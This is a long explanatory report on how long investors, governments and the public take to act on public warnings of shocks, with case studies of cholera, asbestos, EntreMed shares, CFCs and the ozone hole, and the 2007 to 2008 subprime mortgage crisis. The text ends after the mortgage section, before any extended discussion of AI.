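# How long the world takes to recognize a foreseeable shock, and what that implies for AI

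## What a foreseeable shock is and how the delay is measured

A foreseeable shock is a large disruption whose mechanism and likely scale someone described in a dated public document before it happened. The damage to the ozone layer was one. Others arguably include the US mortgage collapse of 2007 and 2008, the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In each case, an informed reader could have learned what was coming and why, but most investors, officials and ordinary people carried on as before. Researchers have also published detailed accounts of how advanced AI could transform economies or endanger people, but nobody can yet say whether those accounts are right, or how long markets, governments and voters would take to act on them if they are.

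### The dates and the gaps between them

"People knew" can mean that one scientist knew or that everybody did, so this report compares cases using two kinds of date. The evidence date is the date of the first public document from which an informed reader could say what was coming and why. A recognition date is when a group visibly began to act on that evidence. Investors, institutions and the general public seldom act at the same time, so a single shock usually has three recognition dates: when investors bought or sold, when governments or other organizations changed their rules or spending, and when ordinary people changed their behavior.

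The recognition lag is the time from the evidence date to a recognition date. Economists also use the phrase for the time a government or central bank takes to notice a shock that has already hit the economy, but here the lag starts before the shock hits. The lead time left is the time that remains to prepare, from recognition to the worst of the shock.

London's cholera outbreak of 1854 shows how the terms apply. John Snow, a physician, had argued in an 1849 pamphlet that contaminated water spreads cholera, so 1849 is the evidence date. Five years later, about 500 people died in ten days in one parish. Snow found that nearly all of the first 83 victims had drunk from the Broad Street pump, and on 7 September he recommended putting it out of use. The authorities removed the handle the next day, which gives an institutional lag of five years. There was almost no lead time, because *Late lessons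 from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) reports that the outbreak was already declining. Most scientists and the General Board of Health still rejected Snow's theory in 1854. The authorities acted anyway, which is a good reason to date recognition by action rather than belief.

Asbestos had a far longer lag. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust consisted of sharp, jagged particles and injured people who breathed it. The UK government decided in 1998 to ban white asbestos. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and the European Environment Agency cited a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 further cancers in western Europe over 35 years, all from past exposure. Lead time can therefore overstate how long people have to prevent harm. Many of the deaths were still to come when the ban was decided, but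 it could not protect people who had already inhaled the dust.

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use a related term, "predictable surprise". According to MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*, they define it as a problem that some people know about, that is getting worse and that will probably end in a crisis, but that decision-makers neglect or respond to too slowly. That definition includes the failure to respond in time, whereas a foreseeable shock can get a prompt response, so the lag has to be measured in each case.

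### What efficient markets would do

Economics makes a definite prediction about one of the three recognition dates. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect all public information. (A weaker version covers only past prices, and a stronger one also includes private information.) *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Competition is supposed to bring this about. If a public fact implies that a share will be worth more, traders who notice it buy, and as Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains, their buying pushes the price up until no bargain remains.

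Fama put the idea in terms of a fair game. Write Φ for everything investors know today, and let the excess return be tomorrow's actual return minus the return they should expect given Φ. Then

E(excess return | Φ) = 0.

No trading rule that relies only on Φ can expect to earn more than the normal reward for holding the asset. For a foreseeable shock, this means the price should move at the evidence date, when the document enters Φ, so the recognition lag for prices should be roughly zero. If a magazine repeats the document's contents a year later, nothing new enters Φ and the price should not move on average.

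The prediction is easy to misapply. Prices reflect probabilities, so if investors thought a drug trial was likely but not certain to succeed, a share that halves on the day the trial fails does not contradict the hypothesis, because the failure was new information. A late price move counts against efficiency only if nothing relevant became known in the meantime, and with most large shocks something did. Also, nobody directly observes the expected return in the formula, so every test of efficiency also tests some theory of how much return investors demand for bearing risk.

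Fama called the hypothesis an extreme null hypothesis and did not expect it to be literally true. But he concluded from the evidence available in 1970 that prices adjust efficiently to obviously public information such as earnings announcements and stock splits.

### EntreMed, 1997 to 1998

A clean test needs a case in which the same information came out twice, and EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Maryland, comes close. It held the rights to endostatin and angiostatin, two proteins from the laboratory of the cancer researcher Judah Folkman that cut off a tumour's blood supply. In late November 1997, *Nature* published Folkman's finding that endostatin made several kinds of tumour in mice nearly disappear. Newspapers covered the finding, including the *New York Times*, on an inside page. EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25 on 28 November. Interest soon faded, as the Los Angeles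 Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity* recounts, and on Friday 1 May 1998 the shares closed at $12.06, below their November peak.

On Sunday 3 May the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about the two drugs. On Monday the shares opened at $85 and closed at $51.81. The one-day rise of 330% added $509 million to the company's market value, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998). By Friday the price had dropped to $33.25. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) reports that it closed above $30 over the next three weeks, still about two and a half times its price before the article. Other biotechnology shares also rose.

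EntreMed's chief financial officer, Nelson Campbell, attributed the jump to wider awareness of the research, not to new findings, in the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. *The Kolata Story* (Lewis, 1998), published in a newsletter for science writers, described the front-page article as "containing no news at all". The evidence date is late November 1997, the recognition date for prices is 4 May 1998, and the lag is a little over five months.

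The story did contain new quotations, including a remark attributed to James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, that Folkman would cure cancer in two years. An investor could reasonably have treated his confidence as information. But Watson denied the remark within days, as TIME's *The Hope & the Hype* reported, and the shares stayed far above their old price. The quotation might explain some of Monday's frenzy, but it does not explain the share price over the following weeks very well.

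Huberman and Regev found that public attention moved EntreMed's price a long way and kept it there without new facts. This shows that information can be public for months without having its full effect on the price. The case doesn't show which price was wrong. Investors may have undervalued the November result, or they may have overvalued it in May; doctors were warning at the time that cures in mice often fail in people.

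### Limited attention

The usual explanation is that investors have limited attention. They have far more public information than they can read, so what they act on depends partly on what they notice. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, built a model on this assumption and showed that two disclosures with identical content can affect investors differently if one is easier to absorb.

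The effect has not disappeared with faster markets. *Front-Page News* (Fedyk 2024) compared equally important articles that did and did not get a prominent position on the Bloomberg terminal, the screen on which many professionals read financial news. In the first ten minutes, the prominent articles drew 240% more trading and produced price moves 176% larger. Prices fully absorbed the prominent articles within an hour, but took more than two days to absorb the others. Two days is short compared with the lag for EntreMed, but terminal users are professionals reading news that somebody has already selected for them, and it takes more work to judge how a mouse experiment in a scientific journal should affect a share price.

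Distance in time seems to matter even more than position on the page. *Attention, Demographics, and the Stock Market* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2005) uses school buses as an example. If a country has unusually many babies in 2004, it will predictably need more school buses in 2010. Fully attentive investors would bid up the shares of bus makers in 2004. Investors who look four years ahead would do so in 2006, and those who wait for the profits to appear would do so in 2010.

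DellaVigna and Pollet then checked which of these patterns fits 48 US industries between 1935 and 2003, using census-style forecasts and surveys of what people buy at each age. Demand growth due to demographics over the next five years did not predict returns, which suggests that prices already included it. Growth five to ten years out did predict returns, with each extra percentage point of annual growth associated with abnormal returns 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the coming year. Investors behaved as if they could see only about five years ahead, which is consistent with analysts making earnings forecasts beyond four years for fewer than a tenth of companies. In the published version, *Demographics and Industry Returns* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2007), a strategy of trading on the forecasts earned about 6% a year after adjusting for risk. They also discuss whether an unmeasured risk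 could explain this, which is the same difficulty with expected returns as before. If their reading is right, investors can neglect even a near-certain change for years because it is far off.

### Triggers and cascades

A trigger is the event that prompted people in general to act on evidence that was already public. It was a front-page story for EntreMed and the outbreak itself for Snow's theory. Triggers vary in how much new information they contain, and some contain almost none, so it is worth asking how much a careful reader would have learned from each one.

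A reader does learn from a front page that everybody else has seen it too. A belief about what other people believe is a higher-order belief, and it can move a price by itself. A trader who thinks endostatin is worth no more than it was on Friday may still buy on Monday morning, expecting others to pay more by noon.

In a cascade, action spreads because each person acts in response to others. Economists often use a narrower definition. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which it is optimal for people to act without regard to their own private information. In its basic example, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private signal about whether it is worthwhile and can see what earlier people did, but not what signals they had. Ann goes first and follows her signal.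 Bob infers Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he does the same as her, and if it disagrees, he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol will adopt even if her own signal is negative, because the two adoptions outweigh it. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her signal to the next person, and everyone after her copies Ann and Bob.

Suppose people choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices but not the private signals behind them. If each signal is right 70% of the time, a long line of people ends up copying the wrong choice about 25% of the time, only slightly better than the 30% error rate of one person alone. If they shared their signals, a large group would almost always choose correctly. In the same way, a crowd of sensible people can ignore a true warning because the first few ignored it.

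Such cascades are also fragile. Carol, who has a negative signal, puts the chance that adopting is right at only about 57%, so a little new public information could change her mind. This is one reason a trigger that contains little new information might have a large effect.

People wait for others partly to learn from them, and partly because being the first to leave a bank or close a school may harm them. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person acts unprompted, which prompts the second, and so on until all 100 have acted. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first person acts. The two groups are almost identical and may have the same evidence, but only the first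 group has a recognition date. It is therefore harder to predict when recognition will come than to establish that the evidence was there.

### Counting the delay in doublings

So far the lags have been in days, months and years. Calendar time is misleading when the threat grows exponentially, that is, when it doubles at regular intervals. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. If a quantity starts at N and doubles every *d* days, then after a lag of *L* days it has reached N × 2^(*L*/*d*). The exponent is the useful number:

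doublings lost = recognition lag ÷ doubling time.

A problem can grow more during a short delay than during a long one if it doubles fast enough. Over a year's delay, something that doubles every two years goes through half a doubling and grows by about 41%. An early epidemic such as COVID-19 can double every three days, so a fortnight's delay allows nearly five doublings and about 25-fold growth, although a year is about 26 times as long.

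The remaining lead time can also be converted from doublings to calendar time. A threat at 1% of its eventual size is easy to dismiss, but it is fewer than seven doublings from full size. That leaves about 13 years if it doubles every two years, and under three weeks if it doubles every three days. Preparations such as building a factory or passing a law mostly do not speed up when a threat grows faster, so both doublings and calendar time are needed to measure the delay.

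The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but actual growth eventually slows, so the formula overstates the effect of very long lags. It also applies only to threats that grow by doubling. For other threats, such as an army on a border, calendar time is the right measure of the lag.

### Which warnings count

All of these measurements depend on the evidence date, which is easy to set too early because somebody has always said that prices are too high or that a plague is coming. A case therefore counts as a foreseeable shock only if a public document, dated before the shock, described what would cause the damage and by what route. A vague worry does not count, even if it turned out to be right. Neither does private knowledge, since nobody outside could have acted on it.

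The document does not have to explain the full mechanism. Snow could say that contaminated water carried cholera and that closing a pump would help, although Robert Koch did not announce the responsible bacterium until 1884. The document also need not have persuaded the experts of its day, but it must give some idea of scale. Deane's 1898 report explains how asbestos dust injures people but does not indicate how many, and it does not mention cancer. The European Environment Agency treats it as the first credible warning, which is fair for the agency's purpose. Under the stricter rule, the report shows only that a hazard was known, so the evidence date for a disaster on the scale of the 1990s would be later and the lag would be shorter than a century.

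A strict rule of this kind limits hindsight without removing it, since people mostly go looking for old warnings after a disaster has happened.

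## The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

Governments and chemical companies were slow to respond to the threat to the ozone layer, as investors were in the EntreMed case. Two chemists explained in 1974 how a common family of industrial gases would thin the layer. The US government banned most spray-can uses of the gases in 1978, but countries didn't agree on a binding international treaty until 1987.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies more than six miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are industrial gases that date from around 1930. Manufacturers came to use them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foam and electronics because they are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic.

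### How CFCs destroy ozone

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* on 28 June 1974 that CFCs would carry chlorine high into the atmosphere, where it would destroy ozone. Their argument combined two earlier findings. James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out that chlorine high in the atmosphere would destroy ozone, though scientists thought very little chlorine was up there (Benedick, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005).

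CFCs do not dissolve in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere cannot break them apart, so they drift upward for years. At 20 to 40 kilometers they meet harsher ultraviolet light, which splits off a chlorine atom (Cl). Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then passes it to a loose oxygen atom. This leaves ordinary oxygen and the same chlorine atom, which can destroy more ozone. The chain stops when the chlorine reacts with something else, mainly methane, but a further reaction can release it again.

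Molina and Rowland estimated that CFC molecules last 40 to 150 years. Even if emissions stopped growing, the amount in the air would therefore rise to 10 to 30 times its 1974 level, and any damage would keep worsening for some time after emissions fell. They did not forecast a percentage loss of ozone, but they calculated that CFCs would eventually release chlorine about as fast as a proposed fleet of high-flying aircraft would release nitric oxide, which earlier researchers expected to cut ozone by 6%. This report uses June 1974 as the evidence date because the mechanism and scale were clear enough by then. Molina and Rowland also noted that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine behaves on the surface of particles.

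### Spray cans first

The theory got little publicity until a meeting of the American Chemical Society that September, as Haas notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). Companies and shoppers then acted before the federal government did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest US maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Other large consumer-products companies followed Johnson Wax. DuPont, the world's biggest CFC producer, promised to stop making the gases if credible research showed a serious threat, but meanwhile lobbied for a delay of two or three years.

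Spray cans released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). So emissions from sprays had fallen by about 40% before the federal ban began.

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, published its findings in September 1976. Its panel calculated that if releases continued at the 1973 rate, ozone would eventually fall by about 7%, with a likely range of 2% to 20%, and that half of that loss would take roughly 50 years. A second Academy committee advised selective regulation within two years if a loss of more than a few percent still looked like a major possibility, according to Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* (1976). Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* reports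 that federal agencies began announcing plans for a phase-out within a month.

The ban came on 17 March 1978 and covered all but "essential" sprays, such as some inhaled medicines. It cut the use of CFCs in US aerosols by about 95% and total US consumption by nearly half, according to the Federal Register (1993).

### The stall

Public interest faded once the spray cans were gone. Most European governments did not copy the ban, and European companies kept selling CFC sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US producers lost about 20% of the world market.

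The forecasts were also unstable. Jacobs reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980) that an Academy panel had raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 16.5%, while a British government report expressed doubt that such figures meant much. The EPA proposed that year to extend controls to other uses. Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 then lowered the estimate to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate further. An official who wanted to wait had a reasonable argument, since the forecast had more than doubled and then fallen by at least three quarters, and nobody had yet confirmed any actual ozone loss. But the forecast had never fallen to zero, and by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the drop in CFCs from sprays.

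In March 1985, 28 countries met in Vienna and agreed to share information about CFCs and monitor the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention contained no controls on CFCs, but it authorized the United Nations Environment Programme to start negotiating them, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

### The hole and why it was a surprise

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. Benedick puts the drop since the 1960s at about 40%, while *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, puts it at about 30%.

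The 1974 theory was right about which chemicals would destroy ozone, but scientists expected the damage in a different place and on a much smaller scale. They thought chlorine would destroy ozone mostly at about 40 kilometers up, where there is little of it, so the total would fall by only about 1% a decade. Bhartia and McPeters, in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), explain that nobody expected to detect such a small change for ten years or more. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, noted that the usual models described a single column of air at 30° north, and that people often accepted the results as true of the whole world.

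The models also left out reactions on cloud particles. In the Antarctic winter, the upper air gets cold enough for clouds to form, and these reactions turn fairly harmless chlorine compounds into ones that destroy ozone when the sun returns. Susan Solomon, Rowland and others proposed this in 1986, and a NASA expedition confirmed it the following year. Ozone loss from CFCs was therefore a foreseeable shock, but the hole over Antarctica was not. Experts had been arguing about whether the warning was exaggerated, when it greatly understated the loss there.

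### What happened to the satellite data

A NASA satellite had been measuring Antarctic ozone since 1978. Its software kept all the data but flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, because nobody had ever reliably recorded a value that low. A popular version of the story, which Benedick repeated to the US Senate, says the computers automatically threw out the low readings as errors. Richard McPeters of NASA called this a myth in a letter printed in The IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

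NASA was running about nine months behind, so it did not process the satellite readings for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. The team noticed a jump in flagged values and checked them against the only ground station whose figures it had, at the South Pole. The station's operators had used the wrong wavelengths, and their incorrect figure of about 300 units made the satellite look faulty. Correct figures from the next spring agreed with the satellite, and in December 1984 the team submitted a summary to a conference to be held the following August.

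Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but the center he wrote to did not handle the satellite data. The British figures were not in the international archive. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, and few people noticed. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Gavin Schmidt blames poor communication between separate groups of researchers.

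Farman was less forgiving, complaining in an interview that a reader quoted under Schmidt's article that NASA was flagging some 70% of its October data and nobody was looking. The conference summary is good evidence that somebody was looking by late 1984. But the public could not have acted on that summary, so the evidence date for the hole itself is still May 1985. Better communication might have brought that date forward by about a year, a small part of the 13-year delay.

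### Did the hole cause the treaty?

A focusing event is a visible event that puts a known problem on the agenda. The ozone hole is a standard example, and many histories treat it as the reason for the Montreal Protocol. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for instance, describes the hole's discovery as spurring the treaty.

Benedick, the chief US negotiator, gives a different account. He told the Senate that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Some researchers blamed air currents and others the solar cycle. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. He says the negotiators acted on a theory and on projections, and that the proof that CFCs had caused the hole came in March 1988, six months after the signing.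 Bhartia and McPeters also think the hole arguably had no direct influence on the decision to sign.

Maxwell and Briscoe disagree, arguing that the hole prompted political action even though its cause was still in dispute. Rowland passed a satellite map of it to the *New York Times*, which printed it in November 1985, and the image drew attention that a declining trend never had. By the spring of 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and the new head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, was saying that society could not risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

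These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Benedick had told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, so he had good reason to keep the ozone hole, a disputed phenomenon, out of the formal case. We can infer little from that about what ministers and company directors were thinking. The mandate for negotiations came two months before the discovery was published, so the hole didn't start the process. It probably made an agreement come sooner and go further, though nobody can show by how much.

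### Substitutes and uniform rules

A CFC molecule does the same damage whether it comes from a hairspray or a refrigerator, and the evidence against both uses dates from the same paper. Yet the United States dealt with sprays in under four years and with most other uses only after 1987. The likeliest explanation is the cost of replacing them. Spray makers could switch to other propellants or to a hand pump, and many had done so before the ban. Refrigeration needed new chemicals. (Sprays were also easier for shoppers to give up, so cost may not be the whole explanation.)

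*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s. It found several candidates, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and it stopped funding the work when the threat of regulation receded. Customers would not pay more while CFCs were legal. Regulators were reluctant to ban CFCs without a replacement, and this reluctance delayed the development of one.

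DuPont broke the deadlock in 1986. That June two of its scientists began reviewing the evidence, and they concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. In September the company endorsed international limits, just after the industry's main lobbying group did. Once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, governments had much less reason to resist limits.

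DuPont said it was following the science, while Maxwell and Briscoe stress its commercial interests. CFCs earned little profit, but their replacements would sell for 5 to 10 times the price, and few rivals could make them. A refrigerator maker could absorb the increase because the coolant was a small part of its costs. Still, CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, so low profits alone can't explain why DuPont acted when it did. By 1986 it also had new projections, renewed public alarm and the prospect of strict rules at home.

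That last threat came partly from a lawsuit. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic CFC production by 1986. Without a treaty, US companies would have faced restrictions that their foreign competitors escaped, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. DuPont had already lost business to Europe that way after 1978, and it supported the treaty only once US officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. European companies resisted longer. Benedick recalls that his team found an official European Community instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

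### How long it took

In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut certain CFCs to half of their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). EPA officials had said, however, that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990.

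| Action | Date | Lag from June 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson Wax drops CFCs | June 1975 | 1 year |
| US ban on most aerosol uses | March 1978 | 3 years 9 months |
| DuPont supports international limits | September 1986 | 12 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | 13 years 3 months |
| Agreement on a full phase-out | June 1990 | 16 years |

The lag was thus under four years for the first partial action and over thirteen for the binding treaty. The threat grew slowly enough to make such a delay survivable. US fluorocarbon production had been rising by 8.7% a year in the 1960s, doubling about every eight years. At that rate, it would have gone through just over one and a half doublings in 13 years, roughly a threefold increase, but the aerosol ban kept actual growth well below that. Lead time is harder to state because CFCs stay in the air so long. When Benedick testified in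 2005, 18 years after the treaty was signed, the ozone layer was only beginning to recover.

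## US housing and subprime mortgages, 2004 to 2008

Some of the most accurate warnings about the US mortgage market came from investment banks, in research notes written for the clients who bought mortgage bonds, but those clients kept buying for more than a year afterward.

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone whose credit record is too weak for an ordinary, or prime, loan. Lenders made about $1.2 trillion of these loans in 2005 and 2006 and turned 80% of them into bonds, according to *The Panic of 2007* (Gorton, 2008). A common type had a fixed rate for two years and a higher, floating rate after that. Borrowers counted on refinancing before the rate rose, which was easy if the house had gained value. Those who lost a job or got divorced could sell the house and repay the loan. Once prices fell, many borrowers could neither refinance nor sell for enough to repay what they owed.

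House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30% (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*). In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) attribute most of the damage that followed to the fall in prices. Many commentators instead blamed the foreclosures on the jump in subprime mortgage payments after two years, but the paper points to loan records showing that the great majority of defaults on these loans came long before the jump.

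### The warnings of 2004 and 2005

In September 2004 Chris Swecker, an assistant director of the FBI, warned publicly that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic. In June 2005 *The Economist* called the worldwide rise in house prices the biggest bubble in history. Both warnings proved largely correct, but neither gives a satisfactory evidence date. Fraud was only one of the problems with the loans. Economists still disagreed about whether houses were overpriced, and even a reader who believed they were could not tell from that how much mortgage investors would lose.

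A bank research note dated 15 August 2005 comes much closer. It analyzed bonds backed by that year's subprime loans under five paths for house prices, each with a probability.

| House prices | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% |
| Slow to 5% annual growth by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Stay flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% |

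The analysts called the last path a "meltdown" and calculated that it would cause losses of 17.1% of the money lent. House prices did slightly worse than this path over the next three years. Gerardi and colleagues report that by 2008, market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on bonds of the same vintage. They withheld the bank's name, but it was probably Lehman Brothers. *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, a blog post about a later paper by two of the same economists, attributes a table of such forecasts from 2005 to Lehman.

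August 2005 is therefore a reasonable evidence date for the mortgage losses, though bank research goes to clients and not to the public. That date is too early for the financial crisis as a whole. In October 2005, analysts at another bank noted that even top-rated bonds could lose their ratings, and that this might be disastrous for investors who had to report their holdings at market prices. Gerardi and colleagues think this is almost exactly what happened in the summer of 2007, but the warning was a brief passage in a report about other things. They found no analyst who had worked out the whole sequence of events by the end of 2006.

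### Right about the damage, wrong about the odds

Gerardi and colleagues wanted to know which part of the forecast had failed. They wrote the growth in foreclosures as a product of two terms, with *f* for foreclosures, *p* for house prices and *t* for time:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The first term on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices, and the second is how fast prices change. Investors who were surprised by the foreclosures must have misjudged at least one of them.

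To test the first term, the economists built the kind of default model that the industry used, gave it only data from before 2005, and then supplied the house prices that actually followed. A model based on Massachusetts homeowners from 2000 to 2004 accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures up to the end of 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63% among those who had bought in 2005. That is a good result for a model whose data included no fall in house prices. But the result depended on the choice of data, so an analyst who wanted a reassuring forecast could have found a respectable model to produce one. A model whose data started in 1990, and so included a real slump, accounted for only a little over half of the foreclosures among the 2004 buyers and one third among the 2005 buyers.

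The economists then read what five large banks and the rating agencies had written between 2004 and 2006. Most of the analysts understood the first term well. In April 2006, for example, one bank compared cities and found that 20% of subprime borrowers were behind on their payments in Greeley, Colorado, where houses had gained 6% since the loans began. In Bakersfield, California, where houses had gained 88%, 2% were behind. If the bank had extended this pattern to a 20% fall in prices, it would have predicted that 35% of borrowers would fall behind by May 2008. The actual figure was 39%.

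The rating agency Standard & Poor's did worse. In September 2005 it considered a scenario in which house prices fell by 30% for half of the loans and by 10% for the rest, and concluded that losses would be 5.8% and that no investment-grade bond would suffer. Analysts at one of the banks objected that their loss estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high. The analysts were still optimistic about subprime bonds because they did not expect the scenario to happen.

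Most analysts mistakenly thought that a 20% national fall in prices was impossible. The August 2005 note shows how much the probability assigned to a crash mattered. At 5%, the meltdown adds 0.05 × 17.1, or about 0.9 percentage points, to the expected loss, whereas at 50% it would have added about 8.6 points. With the probability at 5%, a client could accept the bank's whole analysis of what a crash would do and still see little reason to sell.

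The crash alone can't show that 5% was a foolish estimate, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. Analysts who thought a fall unlikely pointed out that national house prices had not dropped in any year since at least 1972. Others replied that, after adjusting for inflation, these prices had fallen many times. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that, at the start of 2005, a person could honestly believe that prices would not fall much.

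Some of what analysts wrote after the fall began is harder to defend. One bank's monthly updates included the phrases "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and "Near the bottom" in September 2007, but its November 2007 update began with "UGLY!"

### What the managers did with their own money

The banks that published this research were also selling the bonds, so their staff may have known it was wrong and kept quiet. Calomiris (2008) argues that asset managers made these unwise investments because their own interests differed from their clients'. We cannot tell from the research notes whether bank staff were hiding doubts, because they would have written the same things either way.

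Cheng and his co-authors studied the homes that securitization managers bought and sold for themselves, because a manager may gain from selling a bad bond to somebody else but gains nothing from overpaying for a home. They picked 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securitization industry's largest conference in early 2006, and used public records to trace every home the managers had bought or sold. They did the same for two comparison groups, 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

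In 2005, the managers bought 12.1 second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the stock analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for who already had several homes, the managers bought 6.8 more per 100 than the analysts, a gap unlikely to be chance, though the gap with the lawyers could have been. The managers were also less likely than either group to sell a home that year without replacing it. The gap between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California than around New York, where the boom was less extreme.

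Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's home trades from 2000 to 2010 with keeping whatever homes they owned at the start. On this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the stock analysts. Managers at firms that issued the bonds did about 6 points worse than those who worked for investors, the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers had known the truth.

The managers may have bought houses simply because their incomes had risen sharply and they wanted nicer homes. But they were not noticeably careful about price relative to income, as they should have been if they had expected both the housing market and their bonuses to collapse. The records also don't show whether any of them hedged, for instance by betting against homebuilders' shares. And the managers were well paid and did not take out subprime loans themselves, so their purchases indicate what they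 thought about housing in general, not about the riskiest borrowers.

The study makes it unlikely that managers as a group foresaw a general housing crash. It doesn't rule out that a few did, or that bad incentives made the rest less curious than they should have been. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) goes further, arguing, according to the blog post's summary, that insiders and outsiders both badly overestimated house prices and that stories of an "inside job" contradict the basic facts.

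### The ABX index and the events of 2007

Until 2006, investors who distrusted subprime bonds could not easily see what others thought of them, because the bonds did not trade on an exchange and were difficult to bet against. In January 2006, dealers introduced the ABX, a family of indices that tracked the cost of insuring subprime bonds. Each index covered 20 bonds with the same credit rating, and a new series was due every six months. Investors could buy the insurance without owning the bonds, and the index fell as demand for insurance rose.

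Gorton argues that the index created common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Many investors had already suspected a housing bubble, but they disagreed about when it would end and what would happen then, and each placed bets without knowing the others' views. The index combined these views into one public price.

The index for lower-rated bonds barely moved in 2006, then began to fall in the first quarter of 2007. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy on 2 April. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas froze withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their US mortgage holdings. The index for top-rated bonds first showed signs of trouble that month. Yet the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies' shares, reached a record high on 9 October. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September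 2008.

Traders in subprime insurance reacted about a year and a half after the evidence date and roughly a year and a half before Lehman failed. Stock investors as a group took at least 26 months, which left them 11 months before the failure.

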